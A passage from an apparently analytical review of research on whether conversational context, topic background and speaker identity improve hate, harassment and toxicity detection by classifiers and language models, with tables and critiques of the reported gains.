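| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
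| mmBERT-base | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

On hateful replies, including the parent message helped one model and hurt three. mmBERT's score fell by 18 points, a drop so large that it may be due to a poor training run rather than the added context.

Adding the parent comment raised the agreement scores by at most 2 points, even though nobody can reliably judge whether a reply agrees with a comment they have not read. Some replies show their stance without the parent, for instance by opening with "Exactly". But on Kialo, with about as many training examples, the parent added 6 points on a very similar task. Dencker and colleagues' models therefore seem to have made little use of the parent even where they needed it. Their result is good evidence that attaching the parent and training on 6,000 noisy pairs achieves little, but much weaker evidence that the parent contains nothing useful for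 detecting hate.

Their definition of hate may also have limited how much context could help. The coders' guidelines treat insults, slurs and demeaning language as typical signs of hate, and these are usually visible in the reply itself.

### Which messages to include

Much of a long thread is irrelevant to the target. The average training conversation in Nouri and colleagues' data has 22 comments, and some have more than 400. They kept roughly what Reddit shows someone who is writing a reply: the original post, its five highest-scoring replies, the best reply to each of those, and the chain of comments leading to the target. This did slightly better than keeping the most recent comments, but the difference was not significant.

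Most of the benefit came from nearby comments. With one layer, the graph model uses at most three comments, and it reached an F1 of 0.754, about half of the total gain. Two layers raised the F1 to 0.761 and three to 0.762, and further layers added nothing. The "No u" example needed three layers, but such cases must be too uncommon to change the average much.

Together with the Kialo results, this suggests that information about how a few nearby messages relate to each other helps a classifier more than additional messages do. There is still little evidence that this holds for abuse detection. When Penzo and colleagues added author labels to the threads of the 5,651 tweets, macro-F1 fell from 0.814 to 0.794, perhaps because there were too few training examples.

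### Hostile threads as a shortcut

Context can improve a classifier's performance without making it better at interpreting the target message. Harmful messages cluster, as they did in the news comments Yue and Vance studied, so a classifier can use the surrounding conversation to predict that a message is probably harmful, whatever the message says.

A classifier could score well by recognising hostile threads, without judging individual messages. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 messages are in hostile threads, and that 100 of those 200 are harmful, compared with 20 of the other 800. A program that gave every message in a hostile thread the same high score, and every other message the same low score, would have an AUC-ROC of 0.86. The increase from 0.784 to 0.926 in the messaging groups could therefore come partly from recognising hostile threads. That would be useful for deciding where to send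 a moderator, but being in a hostile thread is a poor reason to remove a particular message.

The graph model may have benefited from the same shortcut. On comments for which the annotators had needed context, it was right 74.1% of the time, against 70.7% for the model that saw only the target. (Nouri and colleagues report the relative increase, 4.75%.) On comments that the annotators could judge without context, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 84.2%. If the graph mainly helped the model interpret obscure remarks, the first gain should be much larger than the second. The gains were 3.4 and 2.5 points, and the difference between them is well within the uncertainty of the scores. Nearly all the comments that needed context are abusive, so a model that had only become more inclined to label comments abusive would also have improved on them.

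The largest gain in Anuchitanukul and colleagues' experiments also comes from a test set with only toxic comments, where the model could not raise a false alarm. The set consists of comments from the Contextual Abuse Dataset that needed context, and F1 on it rose from 0.562 to 0.681. Since precision is always 1 on this test set, that corresponds to a rise in recall from about 39% to 52%. On the full dataset, which includes many harmless comments, F1 rose by only 1.4 points.

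A simple control would be to train a classifier on the surrounding messages without the target and measure how much of the gain remains. A stricter test would use calm replies in hostile threads, where judging a reply by the messages around it gives the wrong answer. Anuchitanukul and colleagues created synthetic examples that label a harmless tweet as toxic because someone else was toxic before it. Training on these examples would teach a classifier to fail the stricter test.

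## Prompting experiments that add the surrounding messages

A general language model can read a conversation without training on labelled threads, because it has already learned from large amounts of ordinary text how people answer, tease and insult each other. Researchers only need to add the earlier messages to the prompt. This avoids the shortage of labelled examples that may have held back trained classifiers such as those of Dencker and colleagues. But the model may still use the earlier messages poorly, and few experiments test this directly by running the same model on the same messages with and without the conversation.

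### Adding the thread in stages

In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on comments from 1,989 Reddit communities. Each community has its own rules, and moderators sometimes reply publicly to a comment to say which rule it broke. Kachwala and colleagues paired each of these comments with another from the same discussion that no moderator had answered. They chose the one that had the most earlier comments in common with the rule-breaking one, so that a model would gain little by recognising hostile threads.

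The prompt contains the community's description and rules, and the model must name the rule, if any, that the target comment breaks. The test set has 2,834 pairs, so always answering "No rules broken" scores 50%. Without the surrounding messages, GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, scored 55.0% at its high reasoning setting. Adding the comments that led to the target raised this to 56.2%. The original post raised it to 57.3%, and labels showing which user wrote which comment raised it to 57.7%. Images from the post made almost no difference (57.6%).

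Kachwala and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that anyone can download. Its Instruct versions answer directly, and its Thinking versions reason at length first. The table compares results when the models see only the comment with results when they see the full context, including images. A compliant comment is one that drew no reply from a moderator.

| Model | Violations matched to the right rule, comment alone | With full context | Compliant comments flagged, comment alone | With full context |
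|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B Instruct | 24.1% | 32.6% | 24.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B Thinking | 24.3% | 29.0% | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 27.9% | 29.9% | 25.9% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 31.2% | 32.3% | 50.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | 30.2% | 31.6% | 29.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | 38.1% | 40.3% | 45.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 40.1% | 41.7% | 31.9% | 26.9% |
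| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40.9% | 42.6% | 30.8% | 27.3% |

Every model found somewhat more violations with the full context, and six of the eight also flagged fewer compliant comments. The two smaller Instruct models flagged more compliant comments, which outweighed the extra violations they found and lowered their accuracy by about a point. The added context therefore made one version of the 4B model flag more compliant comments and the other flag fewer. For GPT-5.2, the drop in false alarms is the clearer benefit, since its gain in violations found is within the margin of error.

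These scores probably understate how well the models detect harm, because a model must name the exact rule. In one example, a user writes "You must work for Dell" and calls someone "a right wing a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, but the moderator had cited the rule against calling people paid shills. The answer counts as a miss, though it would have been correct if the task were only to flag harmful comments. Some comments labeled compliant may also have broken a rule without a moderator noticing.

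Many of the rules have nothing to do with harm. With full context, GPT-5.2 scored 69% on civility rules and 44% on rules about staying on topic. Those figures don't show how much the thread helped the model judge civility, the category most relevant to harmful speech. The overall gain of under three points is good evidence that adding the thread doesn't solve Reddit moderation, but weaker evidence about whether it helps models detect insults and hate.

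### Understanding a message and judging it

When a model chooses the wrong rule, it's unclear whether it misread the comment or understood it and judged it badly. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* tests only whether models understand what a message means. It uses messages from the chat platform Discord that an earlier project collected in October 2023 from 55 servers found with keywords such as "drug" and "scam". One of the researchers picked 100 messages that looked hard to understand because of slang, coded terms, abbreviations or local references.

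Three graduate students wrote down what each message meant, first from the message alone and then with the 20 messages before it and the 20 after. In a third round, they could use the channel's whole history, web searches, dictionaries and a language model. They then agreed on a reference interpretation, which a security expert reviewed. The researchers gave two of OpenAI's downloadable models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, either the message alone or the message with the same 40 surrounding messages. The prompt asked for a concise interpretation and contained no examples or hints. Three other students compared every answer with the reference and judged it by majority vote.

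| Reader | Information | Match | Partial match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Message alone | 37 | 31 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 before, 20 after | 58 | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Message alone | 33 | 37 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 before, 20 after | 41 | 32 | 27 |
| Students (average) | Message alone | 2.7 | 4.0 | 93.3 |
| Students (average) | 20 before, 20 after | 5.3 | 13.3 | 81.3 |
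| Students (average) | Full history and outside sources | 62.7 | 24.7 | 12.6 |

The larger model made 21 more correct readings, too many to attribute to chance. The smaller model's gain of eight is less certain because the researchers used a setting that makes answers vary from run to run.

The students worked in Japanese on English slang from communities they didn't belong to, while the models had probably seen much of the slang in training, so the students' low scores are not evidence that people in general are poor at this task. The students improved greatly when they received the full history and the outside sources together, so it is unclear which of the two helped. Their final score is also inflated because the same students wrote the reference. They used a language model in that round, which may have favoured the models' answers as well.

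A model that interprets a message better may not classify it better. One model took "isn't that the cheese pizza video?" to be about pizza and missed a coded reference to child sexual abuse material. A moderation system that made the same mistake would probably let the message through. But a model that interpreted "djs" as something to do with discounts, rather than the department store David Jones, might still have classified the message correctly. The experiment has no labels for harm, so it doesn't measure precision, recall or false-positive rate. Because the researcher chose the messages for their difficulty, context would presumably help less often with ordinary chat.

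Half of the added messages came after the target. These may be especially useful for decoding slang, since people often explain abbreviations and answer questions in the lines that follow. No run used only the 20 earlier messages, so the result doesn't show how many of the 21 extra readings a live filter could have obtained. The result applies best to reviewing a message after someone has reported it. A live system could perhaps get some of the benefit by checking a doubtful message again a few minutes later, but the message would stay up in the meantime.

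### A pipeline for private messages

Private messages are a natural place to expect context to matter, because the people involved know each other and refer back to earlier exchanges. Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, built a detector for Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents. It works in three steps:

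1. The program takes a message and the 50 messages before it, prints them in order, and marks the last one as the message to label.
2. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, receives this conversation with a definition of harassment, a list of rules and three solved examples. It answers 1 for harassment or 0 for none, with a one-sentence reason. A 0 is final.
3. If the answer is 1, the same model receives the conversation again, along with the first answer and its reason. New instructions tell it to be more cautious, and this second answer is final.

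The last step is meant to correct the first stage, which too readily flagged slang and joking as harassment. The last step cut false alarms from 156 to 109, but Lu and colleagues suspect that it also discarded some real but indirect harassment.

They tested the pipeline on 7,525 messages, 40 of which human raters had labelled as harassment. For comparison, they ran the ready-made toxicity classifier toxic-bert and an ensemble of 30 classifiers trained on public datasets.

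| System | Harassment found (of 40) | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout pipeline | 24 | 109 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| toxic-bert | 13 | 135 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Ensemble | 16 | 82 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The pipeline found more harassment than toxic-bert with fewer false alarms, so it did more than lower the threshold for flagging. But more than four out of five of its flags were wrong by these labels. With only 40 positive messages, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.74.

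Lu and colleagues take the result as evidence that conversational context is critical, but the pipeline differs from the older classifiers in other ways, any of which could account for the gain. It uses a far larger model, and its prompt contains the definition that the raters used and examples from the same data. Lu and colleagues also revised the prompts over dozens of rounds, guided by scores on the same messages they used for the final test. They don't report running the pipeline on the last message alone, which would have shown how much the other 50 contributed. When they gave toxic-bert whole conversations, it did worse than on single messages, but that is unsurprising for a classifier trained on short, separate texts.

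The examples that Lu and colleagues published give little reason to think the context helped. In all three published successes, the target message contains an obvious insult, such as "Your entire face look so humiliating". A capable model would probably flag these messages without seeing the surrounding ones. Lu and colleagues paraphrased the messages to protect the people who donated them.

The prompt may make the model less likely to use context to find hidden hostility. Under its rules, passive-aggressive messages are not harassment, the model must answer 0 when unsure, and it cannot use the word "imply" in its reasons. Such rules make sense for reducing false alarms, but they also make it harder to catch a message that is cruel only because of what came before. One of the messages the model missed was "The entirety of her pictures are really hideous", where the conversation was needed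 mainly to identify the victim.

The labels are also a problem. The raters saw ten earlier messages and the model saw 50, so the model could be marked wrong for using something the raters never read. Two raters judged each message, and a third settled disagreements. The first two disagreed on 2.8% of messages, while only 0.5% of the test messages were ultimately labelled as harassment. Some of the 109 "false alarms" are therefore probably messages that one of the first two raters also considered harassment.

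I suspect most of the gain comes from the stronger model and the tailored prompt, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Showing the model earlier verdicts

Another approach is to tell the model how someone has already judged the other messages in the conversation. *Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025) tested this with GPT-4 on threads from banned Reddit communities. It scored the model against experts who had read the earlier comments. The experts marked a comment as inappropriate if it contained explicitly offensive language, such as slurs and profanity, and as targeting if it attacked a person or group.

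GPT-4 received the earlier comments in every run. In one run, it also received labels showing which of them were targeting before deciding whether the last comment was inappropriate. It recognised 10 of 14 inappropriate comments with the labels and 9 of 14 without them. A difference of one comment is no evidence that the labels help, as Barbarestani and colleagues conclude. The comparison also does not test whether the conversation helps, because both runs included it.

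The labels were also confusing because "False" in the prompt meant that an earlier comment was targeting, while "True" as the answer meant that the last comment was inappropriate.

The same reversed coding probably affected a second test, in which GPT-4 saw the thread without labels and had to judge both whether a comment was inappropriate and whether it was targeting. Of 17 comments that were both, it recognised 16 as inappropriate but only 8 as targeting. Of 29 that were neither, it wrongly called one inappropriate and six targeting. Deciding whom a comment attacks is harder than spotting a swear word, and the experts agreed on it less. But with a plainer prompt that also included the earlier comments, GPT-4 missed 14 of the 136 targeting comments and titles in the whole expert-labelled set, compared with 9 of 17 under the confusing prompt.

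The choice of model also mattered more than the labels did. When Barbarestani and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the newer GPT-4o and used the same prompt, the number of missed targeting comments and titles rose from 16 to 41. Readers can therefore easily mistake one effect for the other when a comparison changes both the model and the context, as in the private-messaging study.

Verdicts from other conversations may be more useful than verdicts on the same thread. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev, a model that outputs a choice and a probability instead of written text, on the PluRule comments. Jev chose the correct rule more often when it was also given the five most similar comments from the same community, each with its past moderation decision. Such precedents show what a community permits, which the surrounding conversation may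 not reveal. They differ from conversational context, although some researchers call both "context". In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025), for instance, the retrieved "context" consists of similar labelled messages.

### How much to show

Chat in video games seems a good place to test whether the amount of context matters. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) reports an average of fewer than five words per line in its three datasets, so each line gives little information on its own. Its trained classifier improved when it could read the chat history. Newer prompting experiments have mostly fixed the amount of context in advance.

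*Toxicity in Twitch Chats* gave Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, the ten seconds of chat before each message. The dataset has about 20.2 million messages from 29,001 hours of streams, so ten seconds contain about two messages on average, although busy moments have many more. On a sample of 100 messages, the model agreed with three human raters, who saw the same context, about as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.53 against 0.55). The paper did not run the model without the context, so these results don't show whether the context helped.

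Longer windows have drawbacks besides computing time. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), which used GPT-OSS-120B on chat from the gaming platform, divided the messages into conversations of 50 lines. It stopped at 50 partly because language models tend to make too little use of information in the middle of a long text, which is known as the "lost in the middle" effect. On Discord, several conversations often run through the same channel at once, so extra messages may also come from unrelated conversations.

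The Roblox model labelled each 50-line conversation as a whole. In *SCCD* (2025), GPT-4 likewise labelled entire Chinese comment sessions for cyberbullying, with a precision of 91.4% and a recall of 89.0%. Those scores are far higher than those of Lu and colleagues' pipeline, but the task is different, because a model could label a session correctly even if it misidentified the bully.

When a model has to judge one message, including more of the surrounding messages gives it more chances to judge the wrong one. Lu and colleagues' prompt, like those of Yue and Vance, tells the model to judge only the target message. It is harder to establish how often models ignore such instructions. In the PluRule test, the smallest Instruct model's false alarms rose by 3 points with the thread, another 5 with the original post and another 3 with the images. The model may have been reacting to the post instead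 of the comment, but it could also have become more likely to flag comments in general.

In Barbarestani and colleagues' data, an older OpenAI model doesn't seem to have let hostility in one message affect its labels for neighbouring messages much more than crowd workers did. With their original prompt, which included the earlier comments, the model marked targeting in unbroken runs averaging 4.1 messages, compared with 2.8 for the crowd workers. But the model also flagged more messages overall (188 of 248, against 141), and that lengthens the runs by itself. By a rough calculation, flags scattered at random through threads of average length would form runs of about 2.8 messages at the model's flag rate and 1.9 at the crowd's. The actual runs were nearly 1.5 times as long as that in both cases.

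## Prompting experiments that add background on the topic

Sometimes the surrounding conversation doesn't contain the fact a reader needs to understand a message. On some French forums, users write "Suédois" (Swedes) as a sarcastic code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. In an example from *ToxiFrench* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, interpreted "No more expensive than teachers and Swedes" as a price comparison. People who share a code rarely explain it, so the explanation has to come from outside the conversation.

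It is hard to say how often models misjudge posts because they lack background facts. In *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian posts, a version of Llama 3 trained on the task had an F1 of 0.84 on explicit hate but 0.02 on hate expressed through references to events, public figures or political symbols. *ParsHate* attributes the low score to the amount of knowledge such references require. But the same model scored only 0.04 on sarcasm and figurative language, so it may have failed to learn any kind of implicit hate. A more direct test is to give a model the missing facts and see whether its judgments improve.

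### Sources of background and how they fail

The simplest way to add background is to have a person write it. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic wrote a short description of each of the 15 videos whose Balkan comments they studied. Writing descriptions by hand is too slow for a platform, and the writer has to guess what people will comment on. One video showed a well-known TikTok user throwing money in the street. Several comments were about his hair, which the description didn't mention, and the models missed or misjudged some of those comments.

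A model can write the description instead. In *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025) did this for YouTube comments in Tigrinya, a language with about 10 million speakers, mainly in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that accepts video, described what was on screen, and GPT-4o revised the text. The videos averaged 28 minutes, but the small model received at most the first 20 minutes of each. It was also instructed to describe visible people, objects and actions, so its description of a political interview might contain little about the politics.

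Retrieval takes the facts from an existing source, usually with a program that finds the names in a post, links each to an encyclopedia entry and adds the entry's opening sentences. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) tried this on 21,480 tweets, and the program found at least one link for only 45% of them. In a random sample of 100 tweets, it made 79 links, 18 of them wrong, and missed 28 other names. It handles lower-case names poorly, and these are common on social media. For a tweet about "trump" seeking visas for foreign workers, it supplied the definition of a trump in card games.

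Other systems fetch the passages whose wording is most similar to the post. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph*, point out that this tends to fail on implicitly toxic posts, because vague wording matches irrelevant passages. They instead build a network of short statements, such as "white lives matter is against black lives matter", and a program retrieves only those that connect the concepts in the new post. This should retrieve less irrelevant material. However, a language model extracted all the statements from posts already labelled toxic, so the ones the program retrieves will tend to be hostile.

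A curated list of hateful terms is easier to control. *Explain the Flag* (2026) combined such lists with language models in Greek, English and French. The combination did better than the models alone and also tended to flag borderline expressions.

### Video descriptions for Balkan comments

Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic ran four models on 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments, 2,300 of them toxic and 2,200 harmless. Each pair of figures below gives the result without the video description, then with it. The last column is an estimate, explained after the table.

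| Model | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Recall expected from a lower threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.79 | 332 → 467 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.58 → 0.69 | 86 → 105 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.79 | 199 → 303 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 83 → 165 | 0.65 |

F1 rose by 0.07 to 0.10 for every model. But every model also flagged more harmless comments, so some of the increase in recall could come from the models flagging more comments of every kind.

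A rough calculation can separate the two. Suppose a model gives each comment a hidden toxicity score and flags those above a threshold, and that the scores of toxic and harmless comments form two bell curves of equal width. If the description only lowered the threshold, the new recall would be

R = Φ(Φ⁻¹(R₀) − Φ⁻¹(F₀) + Φ⁻¹(F₁))

where R₀ and F₀ are the recall and false-positive rate without the description, F₁ is the false-positive rate with it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat this estimate by 6 to 9 points, so the description seems to have helped them tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Claude 3 Opus fell slightly short of it. For that model, the whole gain could come from flagging more freely.

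Without the video's description, all four models missed the comment "Why did they elect a sick person?" All four flagged it once the description told them that the video showed a Serbian politician struggling through an interview. With that context, what looked like a question about health becomes mockery of a particular person.

The background had the opposite effect in the football example. Under a video of a match, someone wrote "He should have received veteran status for this undertaking." The "undertaking" was a foul that stopped a counter-attack and may have kept Serbia from winning. The comment jokingly praises the player as a war hero, and its word for veteran, *branitelj*, literally means defender. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged the comment as toxic once they had the background.

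The models answered only 0 or 1, so their output does not show why they flagged the joke. The combination of Serbia and war veterans probably suggested the wars of the 1990s, leading the models to mistake a joke about a foul for a taunt. In their conclusion, Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic instead attribute over-flagging to descriptions that did not cover subjects raised in the comments, such as a foul. If so, the description gave the setting of the joke but not its subject, and a fuller one might have prevented the error.

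The extra false alarms would matter more where toxic comments are rare. If 7.6% of comments were toxic, as in Yue and Vance's news comments, the description would help Gemini 1.5 Pro find about 14 more toxic comments per 1,000 comments, but the model would also wrongly flag 44 more. GPT-4.1 would find about eight more and wrongly flag eight more.

The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the number of comments, because there were only 15 descriptions and the people who wrote them had also labelled the comments. They could easily have chosen, without meaning to, the details that made the toxic comments recognisable. Automatically generated descriptions would not have that advantage.

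### Titles and generated descriptions for Tigrinya comments

Gaim and colleagues used automatically generated descriptions and the video titles on a test set of 450 abusive and 450 harmless comments. The few-shot prompts included four solved examples. F1 scores are macro-F1. The flag rates are estimates from the published scores, which are slightly inconsistent with one another, and could be off by two or three points.

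| Model and prompt | F1, comment alone | F1, with video information | Flag rate, comment alone | Flag rate, with video information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 71.05 | 74.70 | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 72.06 | 74.53 | 58% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, zero-shot | 59.20 | 72.02 | 15% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, few-shot | 79.31 | 78.21 | 48% | 38% |
| Gemma-3 4B, zero-shot | 61.13 | 53.45 | 62% | 23% |
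| Gemma-3 4B, few-shot | 49.33 | 47.13 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, zero-shot | 36.93 | 48.26 | 97% | 69% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the largest gain in the table, 12.82 points, but it started very low. Without the video information or examples, it found fewer than a third of the abusive comments. With the video information, it found about half. Four solved examples raised its F1 by 20 points without any video information, and adding the information then lowered it by 1.10 points. That loss is too small to mean much by itself. The change in the flag rate is more interesting, because the video information made the model flag more comments without examples but fewer with them.

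For Sonnet, then, the background seems to have provided some of the same benefit as the examples. A model that is poorly calibrated for flagging comments in an unfamiliar language may change how often it flags them in response to any extra material in the prompt. GPT-4o's gain of 3.65 points without examples also came with a much higher flag rate. It found more abuse but produced many more false alarms.

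F1 can be misleading for the small models. Llama-3.2 3B gained 11 points because it no longer labeled nearly every comment abusive, but its accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. With examples in the prompt, it gave invalid answers to more than 61% of the comments. Gemma-3 4B lost almost 8 points because it stopped flagging most of the abuse it had caught before.

The annotators seem to have judged the comments without the videos, which may also have limited the measured benefit. Gaim and colleagues trained five small classifiers on the same data, and all five were worse at detecting abuse when they also received the title, some slightly and others clearly.

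### Background on names and on whole posts

Brook and Markov used Gemini 2.0 Flash only to write the background, and a small trained classifier to judge the tweets. The background covered either the tweet as a whole or the people, groups and other named things in it. The tweets came from accounts of known hate groups, and 38% were hateful, mostly implicitly.

They tried four ways of adding background to a tweet. Two are also used in the classifiers that read conversations: joining the texts or encoding them as separate vectors. The third feeds the background's vector into the encoder along with the tweet's words. The fourth has Gemini rewrite the tweet to include the background. Without any background, macro-F1 was 0.72.

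| Way of adding the background | Background on names | Background on the whole tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Append it to the tweet | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Join separate vectors | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Feed it into the encoder | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Rewrite the tweet | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Background on names helped only when it was supplied as separate vectors, which raised the score by one point. The Wikipedia sentences from the linking program lowered the score to 0.70. When the classifier had to identify the kind of implicit hate in a tweet, background on names lowered its score from 0.51 to 0.49 or lower under all four methods, while background on the whole tweet raised it to 0.53.

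Length may be one reason for the difference. The average tweet had 17 tokens and the average background on a whole tweet had 78, so the background can outweigh the tweet when the two are joined into one text, but not when each has its own vector.

Out of about 4,300 tweets, even the best version wrongly flagged 187 harmless ones and missed 158 hateful ones that the classifier given only the tweet had labelled correctly. Some of these changes are probably noise, since two training runs of the same classifier would also label some tweets differently. One of the harmless tweets was a warning that "this is what becoming a groyper does to your life". Gemini correctly explained that groypers are a far-right, white nationalist movement, and the classifier then labelled the warning as hate. Added background can also cause the classifier to miss hate. For "yes kill all christians", Gemini added remarks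 on the history of Christianity and noted that many definitions treat such calls as hate speech, yet the classifier stopped flagging the tweet.

The whole-tweet background contains something close to a judgment of the tweet as well as facts, because Gemini was prompted for "any implicit meaning or sarcasm". Part of the improvement from this background could therefore come from Gemini's judgment. That judgment cannot have been a very good guide by itself, though, because Gemini's yes-or-no classifications scored only 0.70.

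### Missing facts or an expectation of hostility

The groyper tweet is the clearest case of background biasing a system towards finding hostility. The added fact was true and relevant, but it was about the people the tweet's author was warning against. A small classifier that relies on the general content of a text is especially prone to this mistake. Larger models can make it even without added background. Zhao and colleagues describe one that flagged "forget this white nationalist mess", possibly because of the words "white nationalist".

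Adding background raised the flag rate for all four models on the Balkan comments, but lowered it by ten points or more in three of the seven Tigrinya setups. This counts against priming as the main effect, since priming would nearly always raise the rate. Three models also distinguished harmful from harmless Balkan comments better with background. I think the descriptions supplied missing knowledge there and also made the models somewhat more likely to flag any comment. The Tigrinya changes look more like the result of unstable thresholds in a language the models handled poorly.

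Newer models have since replaced all of these, and there seems to be no direct replication of the Balkan or Tigrinya experiment on current models. The closest newer test is in *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026), which also uses an old model, Llama 3.1 8B. On 1,120 Italian Facebook comments, adding the headline of the news story raised recall from 0.771 to 0.891 with an English prompt and from 0.838 to 0.865 with an Italian one. But every comment in the test is misogynistic, so these gains could come from the model understanding the comments better, from it being more likely to label any comment misogynistic, or from both.

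Crescenzi and colleagues also retrieved Wikipedia pages, slang definitions and passages from two books on misogyny. With the Italian prompt, adding slang definitions raised recall from 0.865 to 0.916, so the model correctly flagged about 57 more comments. But the program found a slang entry for only 9.7% of the comments, about 109. Unless the score covers only those comments, the definitions could explain the whole gain only if more than half of the 109 changed from missed to flagged. Without the definitions, the model had missed fewer than one in seven comments overall, so part of the gain probably came from some other change in the prompt.

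On 2,344 English posts, many with open slurs, the model found 96.6% of the misogyny without added context. Adding slang definitions lowered that to 80.6%, and adding the book passages lowered it to 72.3%. Priming predicts the opposite, that text about misogyny would make the model more likely to call a post misogynistic. The passages may have distracted the model from insults that were plain without them.

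Retrieval improved the model's explanations of comments more convincingly than its detection of harmful ones. One reader commented in Italian that silence is dignified, on a post about Elena Cecchettin, who had spoken publicly after her sister's murder. Without retrieval, the model took the comment to mean that women are exploited to attract attention. With the Wikipedia page on the murder, it recognised the implication that women who speak publicly about their suffering are undignified. The page supplied a fact the model needed to interpret the comment, but a model can flag such a comment for the wrong reason, and recall would still count that as correct.

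To test whether a model uses the facts in the added background or only reacts to its hostile tone, researchers would need harmless comments on hostile subjects, such as warnings about extremist groups and jokes about a match between old enemies. With accurate background, the model should flag fewer of these comments if it uses the facts, and more if it only reacts to the tone.

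## Telling the model who is speaking

"Intergenerational SLUR friendships are soooo important" comes from a real tweet, with SLUR replacing an insulting name for queer people. If the author is queer, the tweet is an affectionate remark about their own community, but from someone else it may be mockery. The right verdict depends on who wrote it, so background on the topic isn't enough.

The speaker's identity matters more for some reclaimed slurs than for others. "Queer" has become a widely accepted name that people use with pride. The n-word can express camaraderie between Black speakers but remains unacceptable as a general name for Black people.

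Human raters take authorship into account. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) told some raters the likely dialect or race of a tweet's author. Those raters judged tweets in African American English less offensive than did raters who saw only the text. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) paired statements with invented speakers and situations. "Your English is very good" can be a compliment from a teacher to a student, but an insult from a white man to a colleague who isn't white.

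One way to find out whether such leniency is a correction is to ask members of the group that the slur targets.

### A test with gender-queer raters

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, did this with models that are now mostly outdated (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B). They started with tweets from about 3,000 users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They then picked tweets that used a slur in a possibly harmless way and that Detoxify, a ready-made toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic. Removing the slurs left 109 templates, which they filled with eight slurs in turn.

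Six gender-queer raters (transgender or non-binary people) judged the resulting posts, with two raters for each post. They judged every post twice, first assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur names and then assuming that the author did not. They called 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% when they assumed an out-group author. Most of the posts they considered harmful even from an in-group author applied the slur to other people. The raters were more lenient toward out-group authors who quoted a slur, discussed it or objected to someone else's use of it.

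The instructions account for part of this gap. Dorn and colleagues gave the raters a definition with eleven kinds of harm, and nine of them, including attacking or negatively stereotyping a minority, count only when an out-group member does them. A rater who followed the definition strictly would have had to label a lot of abuse between members of the same group as not harmful. The direction of the gap is believable, but its size reflects the definition as much as the community.

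The models received the same definition and gave each post a harm score from 0 to 1. Dorn and colleagues compared three prompts:

1. The first contained only the post.
2. The second also stated the author's group, for example "An ingroup member wrote the following post."
3. The third stated the group and added four solved examples with explanations. In one, a trans author describes a customer who refused to pay because a "transvestite" was serving her. The explanation says that recounting such an experience is not harmful.

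| Model | Prompt | F1, in-group author | F1, out-group author | Recall, out-group author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Post only | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| | Group stated | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| | Group and explanations | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA 2 | Post only | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| | Group stated | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| | Group and explanations | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | Post only | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
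| | Group stated | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| | Group and explanations | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

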